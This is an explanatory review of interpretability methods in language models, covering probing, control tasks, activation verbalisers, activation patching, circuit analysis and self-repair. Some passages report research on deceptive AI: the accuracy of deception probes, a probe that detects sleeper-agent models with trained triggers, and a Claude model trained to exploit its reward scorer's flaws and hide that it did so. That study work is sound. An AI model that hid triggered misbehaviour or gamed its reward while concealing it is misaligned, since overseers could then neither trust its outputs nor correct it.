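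The disturbance evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. The score also depended heavily on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed the same trained model a few layers later, its accuracy fell to 37.7%. They add that the probe's success does not show that the model's answers rely on the trace the probe found.

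## From information in the activations to information the network uses

Rubin and colleagues' probe detected a trace of the disturbance even in an untrained network, which had not learned to use it. In a trained network too, a probe can show that an activation contains information, but only other experiments can show that the network uses it.

### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model has registered, by the end of "The keys to the cabinet", that the subject is plural. She collects several thousand sentence openings and labels each one 1 for a plural subject or 0 for a singular one. She runs the model on every opening and records the vector $h$ at one layer and one position, for example the last word. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. She then fits a linear probe,

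$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h$. Gradient descent adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for plural subjects and close to 0 for singular ones. Finally, she measures how often the probe is right on openings that she kept out of its training. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the probe's answer depends on how far along that direction an activation lies.

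The choice of test sentences affects what the score means. The probe may have learned a list of nouns if the same nouns appear in training and testing, or learned to detect length if the plural sentences tend to be longer. Even if the researcher rules out both possibilities, a score of 98% shows only that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can predict whether the subject is singular or plural.

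A high score is even weaker evidence when the probe is more powerful. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Such a probe could work out the grammatical subject itself, as it could from the raw text. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can do little computation of their own.

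Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that an activation pattern represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, which is the only condition a probe tests. It must also influence the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the feature.

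The requirement that error be possible separates representations from mere traces. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree relies on them to get its age right. A driver does rely on a fuel gauge, so if it sticks at "full" when the tank is empty, the driver will pass petrol stations without stopping. Similarly, if an activation represents the subject's number, it should often hold the singular value when the model mistakenly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is".

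### Presence without use

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's score was due to the probe itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe uses the activations of the language model ELMo to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cabinet" might always count as a verb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control task.

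A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have done better because it makes individual words easier to identify, not because it encodes more grammar.

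Control tasks assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because a representation that identifies a word makes any label attached to that word easier to learn. The study's own probe, which prompted the language model, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the study pointed to the opposite conclusion. Selectivity is therefore useful as a warning about memorisation, but it doesn't measure how much a network has learned.

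Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the network needs the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on natural language inference, the task that HANS was built for. They filtered the training data so that a property such as verb tense, or whether the subject was singular or plural, could not help predict the answer. Probes still recovered these properties from the trained networks well above chance. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In artificial tasks, networks also encoded properties that varied at random.

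Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested use directly, in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations and then removed the direction it had found. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing each activation with

$$h' = h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could recover the property. They then let BERT finish its computation with the altered activations. Erasing information about coarse parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy at naming the words in a text from about 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to about 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on a property. A probe could tell with about 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but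 erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at all.

Many later experiments took a shortcut and removed only the first direction a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this fails, using the example of an activation $h=(y,y)$, which stores the same fact twice. Suppose the probe reads the first number. Removing that number leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly from the second. If later layers read the first number, the network fails even though the information is still present. If they read the second, the network works as before, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it did not need the information.

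Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In the bracket task, the networks lost close to a third of their accuracy when Jiang removed one direction, but a refitted probe performed as well as before. In another task, the removal did little harm, and the refitted probe again recovered. When Jiang removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had, two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. In every pretrained model in the study, probes worked best several layers after the layer where ablation did the most damage. Researchers who choose a layer by probe accuracy can therefore pick the wrong one for studying what the network uses.

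Erasure also has limits. Jiang's procedure removes only what a linear probe can recover, so information in some other form may survive. Barez and colleagues add that the network may have been using the information even if erasing it does not change performance, since another pathway could have taken over. Removing hundreds of directions can also damage other information, so the comparison with random directions matters.

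Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for specific shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

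### A board that nobody showed the network

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers found information with a probe and then found evidence that the network uses it. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on about 20 million games. They gave it each game only as a list of the squares played, without a picture of the board or the rules.

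After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. That copy was almost as accurate on games that began with the fourth. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about 20% of squares wrong, which was not much better than linear probes did on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong.

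To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in a different state. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. This meets all three of Harding's conditions, since the edited activations misrepresented the game in progress and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

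Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. When they trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose above 99% in the later layers. The network has to predict moves for both players, and these labels make the rule for a legal move the same for each.

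A short calculation shows why the original labels needed a more powerful probe. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal, so its colour is the product $mt$. Suppose the activations hold $m$ and $t$ but not their product. A linear probe for colour would need numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that make $\alpha m+\beta t+\gamma$ positive whenever the disc is black and negative whenever it is white. Adding the two black cases gives $2\gamma>0$, and adding the two white cases gives $2\gamma<0$, so no such numbers exist. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product itself. The first study's successful probe therefore probably computed part of the answer itself, by converting the network's "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

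The linear probes also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation, which worked about as well as the earlier method. The information had been in a linear form all along, but researchers missed this while they used labels natural to a human spectator.

These experiments show that the network keeps track of the board and uses it to choose moves, but not how it works out the board from the moves played so far. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by researchers working with Nanda, reported many neurons that follow rules about small parts of the board. One such rule might be that a particular disc has flipped if someone has just played on a certain square and certain squares next to it are occupied. The researchers' best guess was that the network computes the board with a large collection of these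 rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact procedure.

Other tests of Othello models support a limited reading of "world model". In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether models treat different move lists alike when they lead to the same position. A model trained on random legal games mostly did, but one trained on championship games did not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa's group further trained sequence models to output the board. When a model got the board wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Training a network to predict legal moves does little to preserve distinctions that don't affect those moves. A decodable board that drives the output is therefore compatible with local rules, gaps and missing details, and does not show that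 the network has learned Othello's rules in the form a person would state them.

### From a firing feature back to a process

Neuroscientists have long had to deal with a related mistake. Brain-imaging studies typically give people a task and measure which regions become active. In *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack used the term "reverse inference" for reasoning in the other direction, from activity in a region to the mental process associated with it. This inference is weaker the more often the region is also active during other processes. Using a database of published studies, Poldrack estimated that activity in Broca's area, a region associated with language, should raise the probability that a task involves language from 50% to only 69%.

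The same reasoning applies to a feature in a language model. Suppose that a feature fires on 80% of deceptive texts and on 5% of other texts, and that 2% of all texts are deceptive. Among 10,000 texts, 200 are deceptive and the feature fires on 160 of them. It also fires on 490 of the other 9,800. The probability that a text is deceptive, given that the feature fired, is

$$\frac{160}{160+490}\approx 0.25$$

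Someone who labels this the "deception feature" and treats each firing as deception will be wrong about three times in four. The feature is still informative, since a firing raises the probability of deception from 2% to 25%. But if the researchers had tested it on a set with equal numbers of deceptive and other texts, 94% of its firings would have been on deceptive ones. When 2% of texts are deceptive, a feature that catches 80% of them can fire on no more than about 0.18% of the rest if 90% of its firings are to be on deceptive texts.

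Real deception probes can do better than this invented one, but how often their alarms are right still depends on the proportion of deceptive texts. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set a probe to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats with Llama 3.3 70B. It then caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. If it caught 95%, about 66% of its alarms would be right if 2% of responses were deceptive, but only about 9% would be if 0.1% were.

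These calculations address only whether a text belongs to a category, not whether the network is carrying out the process that the category suggests. A feature that fires on deceptive texts might respond to any mention of lying, including in a crime novel or a lesson on fraud. Testing it on texts that discuss deception without practising it could show whether it does, but collecting more deceptive texts would not.

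The distinction may not matter when a probe is only used to detect misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe's direction came from the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, on the same scale as the reasoning probes, although no examples of the trigger were used to build it. Someone could monitor the model with this probe without knowing whether the network itself uses that direction, but they would need to know this to explain the misbehaviour.

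### Translating activations into sentences

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to describe activations in words. These systems, called activation verbalisers, insert an activation from the model under study into a second model, often a copy of the first. Patchscopes inserts the activation into a suitable prompt and lets the second model continue without extra training. Other methods, including those called activation oracles, train the second model on activations paired with questions and correct answers.

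Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a verbaliser without knowing the correct answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation $\hat h$. Training rewards them for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

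$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the text was no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

The text can get a high score without being true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They also checked whether the text carried a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

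Yet the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was processing. Removing a true statement worsens reconstruction more than removing a false one on average, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is inherent in the method. The reconstructor needs a description that distinguishes an activation from others. A description can do that and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them accurately.

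An experiment with a smaller model supports their argument. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and the other trained starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. By the end of training, the second scored 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, although 99.3% of the second's statements about the text were implausible. Training did remove material that was no help at all. A sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, added to every starting description, disappeared within 100 steps.

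Part of the explanation may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose starting descriptions covered only the end of the text reached 0.67. The experiment used one small model and relatively little data, and even the ordinary autoencoder's descriptions were much less accurate than those from Anthropic's best. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were right, compared with 24% of claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking anything important by another method.

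### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A description may be true without coming from the target model's own processing. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it may work out roughly what the input was and guess the answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbaliser answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model also answered 64% correctly when given the original text and no activations. The researchers then reconstructed the input using activations from every word and answered from the reconstruction, which matched the trained verbaliser on most of the questions.

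They next taught the target model facts that no verbaliser could know, about invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The target learned them, but both verbalisers scored zero on every kind of question. The researchers then taught the facts to the verbaliser instead and took activations from a target that had never learned them. The trained verbaliser correctly named a person's favourite food 45% of the time. The activations could have supplied the person's name, but the food must have come from the verbaliser because the target had never learned it.

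These results suggest that, in a convincing test, the answer should be something that the target model has computed or learned, that the verbaliser does not already have, and that another model cannot work out from the text alone. If experimenters change the activation but not the text, the description should change accordingly. To show that the network uses the information, they would also have to predict and observe a change in its behaviour.

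Models trained to keep a secret word come close to meeting the first part of this test, because the word never appears in the conversation. In Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when the researchers kept only cases in which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, though this left about a fifth of the cases. Requiring agreement helps filter out details that the oracle invents at random, but it would not remove a wrong answer that the oracle gives consistently.

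Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents describing an Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, although the texts used to train the autoencoder did not include those documents. However, both halves of the autoencoder began as copies of the altered model, so the verbaliser may have produced the name from its own weights rather than from the activations. The descriptions are still useful to someone auditing what the model learned, but they are weaker evidence that a particular activation contained the name.

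Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model does not report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B a text and asked for the writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its activations instead of the text. The activations evidently contained something useful, but this does not show that Qwen had worked out the writer's age. They may have preserved clues about style from which the verbaliser, which wrote the descriptions, inferred it. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was more accurate than Qwen was with either the text or the descriptions, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use.

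Their tests also show that better reconstruction does not always mean more useful descriptions. Every ability they measured improved during the first 100 training steps, but the ability to reveal a book's period, or the method behind an answer to a mathematics problem, later declined while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims for a further 50 steps at the end made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

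One of their tests measured whether a description of Qwen's activations could show which information Qwen had used. They gave Qwen multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong answer, and checked whether Qwen's mistake disappeared when they removed the mark. A judge then had to tell from the description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate finding that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

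Experimenters can also edit the description of an activation and test how the edit affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the previous line mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. In a second experiment, Opus 4.6 was choosing even numbers because its prompt indicated that they earned a reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model chose odd numbers more often.

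The second edit is more informative because it did not mention odd numbers, so it could not simply have made those words more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the choice, but point out that this state could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards certain outputs. Adding the difference might also work like adding a sentence to the prompt, which would influence the model whether or not the original description was right.

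## Interventions: from affecting the output to playing a definite role

The edit to Claude Opus 4.6 turned its choices towards odd numbers but did not show what the edited state represented. Most experiments that change a network's activations leave a similar question open. Their logic comes from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, which Millière and Buckner apply to neural networks. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed. If a researcher changes the output of an attention head and the model's answer changes, she has good reason to call the head a cause of the answer. She does not yet know what the head contributes, as with the song region that experimenters silenced in the zebra finch's brain.

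### Removing, swapping and adding activations

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the average size of an activation, so setting it to zero can disrupt them even if the ablated component carried nothing relevant to the task. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so if every sentence in the set has a plural subject, the average still carries the information that the subject is plural. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input, which is a value the network does produce. The result depends on which input the experimenter picks, so she has to average over several.

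In activation patching, the experimenter picks the other input deliberately. Millière and Buckner use the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The experimenter runs the model on the France prompt and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Germany prompt, and it answers "Berlin". She runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the France prompt. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that activation carries something that affects the answer.

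Researchers usually measure the effect of a patch with logits, the scores the model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin" is 4 on the French prompt, −4 on the German prompt and 2 after the patch. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 75%. Repeating this for each head and layer maps where the relevant information is.

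The map does not show what that information is. A head with a high score might carry the country, France, or the answer, "Paris". To find out which, the experimenter could patch the same activation into "The language people speak in Germany is". This should push the model towards "French" if the head carries the country, but not if it carries the answer.

The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Patching French activations into the German prompt tests whether a component is enough to restore "Paris", while patching German activations into the French prompt tests whether the component is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, the first experiment will detect both and the second will detect neither. If both heads are necessary, the results are reversed.

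Steering adds a direction $v$ to an activation, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Ferrara did this with the pain direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) says that successful steering provides a control handle, but warns against concluding that the model represents the concept along that direction. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the added vector may act through a route the model does not normally use.

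### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. One way to do the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the remaining one.

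To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three different names, but let the change reach only a chosen destination, without passing through other attention heads. The first destination was the output logits, where only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. They then targeted the queries of those heads, which determine where the heads attend, and continued back towards the input. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

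| Heads | Where they act | Role that Wang and colleagues assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Word after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Second "John" | Do the same, using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
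| Name mover | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Take over copying when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. Wang and colleagues used evidence besides patching to assign these roles. They found that, on average, 59% of the name movers' attention went to the indirect object, and that the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score. They then calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose scores the head would raise most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

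They tested the whole circuit in three ways. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the average that remains after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit. The circuit is faithful if these are close. The two values differed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be missing something. A model might contain two separate circuits that each do the whole task, and finding one of them would be enough for a perfect score. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and calculated

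$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

This was small when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for sets that would maximize it, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The full model was therefore using something missing from the circuit. The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no superfluous heads. To pass, a head had to affect the logit difference once some set of other heads had been removed. All of them did, though some changed it by only about 1% of its original value.

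A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, differed from the model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But it did much worse when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete explanation. The tests also left all the MLPs running. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

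The explanation did lead to a successful prediction about new sentences. If the model works by detecting which name appears twice, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence about Mary having a good day, between the one that introduces the two names and the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23.4% of these passages, but on only 0.4% when the middle sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour their analysis had not covered.

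### Parts that compensate for each other

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had caused this. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

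"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance on factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit when later layers can respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation might also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

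Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This effect is called self-repair. It has been found in several families of models, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

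Some self-repair has simpler causes than other components taking over the removed component's role. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make this vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for 30% of self-repair. This rescaling occurs even when the removed head is in the last layer, where no later layer could replace it. Another cause is erasure. If one component adds $x$ to a logit and this causes a later one to subtract $0.7x$, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

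Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined seven model families and found that in five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer therefore also removes the correction it would have triggered, which could explain part of what looks like repair.

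A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think this is mostly not a problem for circuit searches, because they only need to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads matter far more than the rest. Heads near the borderline could still be misclassified.

### Patching that activates a dormant pathway

Patching can also make a component look more important than it is. Because networks often spread information across many neurons, researchers sometimes patch a single direction $v$ and leave the rest of the activation alone. To patch from input A into input B along a direction of length 1, they compute

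$$h'_B = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching a subspace of activations can mislead, using a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$. The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also holds $x$ but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

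Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses variation in the first unit, which is disconnected, to activate the second, which is normally dormant. The third unit, which normally determines the output, does not change. The experimenter could still wrongly conclude from the output that the network stores $x$ along the patched direction.

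Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used a search procedure to find directions that made the model act as though the two names had swapped places. One direction was in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter, and another was in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

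| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| Only the direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the entire MLP made the model slightly better at the task, but patching one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the MLP's output eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

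In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that a trained network's activations naturally vary along directions that have no effect on later layers, so a genuine representation may have a disconnected part too. They also note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component whose patching removes half the logit difference matters even if this alone rarely changes the answer.

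Wu and colleagues also claim that the test rejects the right answer in the three-unit network. Patching the third unit gives an output of 5, but they calculate an output of only 1.8 after removing the disconnected part of that direction. The patching formula requires rescaling the remaining part to a length of 1, which they did not do. With rescaling, the hidden activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because only one direction can affect a single output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works.

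The two groups' measurements on GPT-2 agree closely. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers in the intended way, while the one in the MLP changed about 4%. The strongest reason to distrust the MLP direction is that patching the whole MLP had no such effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of activations in the MLP might carry the information and normally cancel out, but they consider this implausible because they expect to find such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate.

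### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps researchers choose which weights to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the probability back.

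Next they used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer. They tried it at several layers for each fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But this success also means that editing can override a fact at layers where tracing does not find it.

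Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change that ROME makes, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. Causal tracing tests which activations can restore the original answer, while editing tests which weights can be changed to produce a new one, so Hase and colleagues' result does not show that tracing misidentifies what the model normally uses.

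### Why the same circuit can get different scores

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers remove the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices. When they retested known circuits, including the one for indirect objects, seemingly minor changes in method had large effects on the scores.

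Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. The remaining heads could still pass information through connections outside the circuit. Ablating those connections too is a stricter test. The replacement value also changes what the circuit has to do. An average over sentences from the same template preserves their grammar, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. With zero ablation, it may also have to make up for missing grammatical information. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that a circuit's score reflects both the circuit and the method of testing it.

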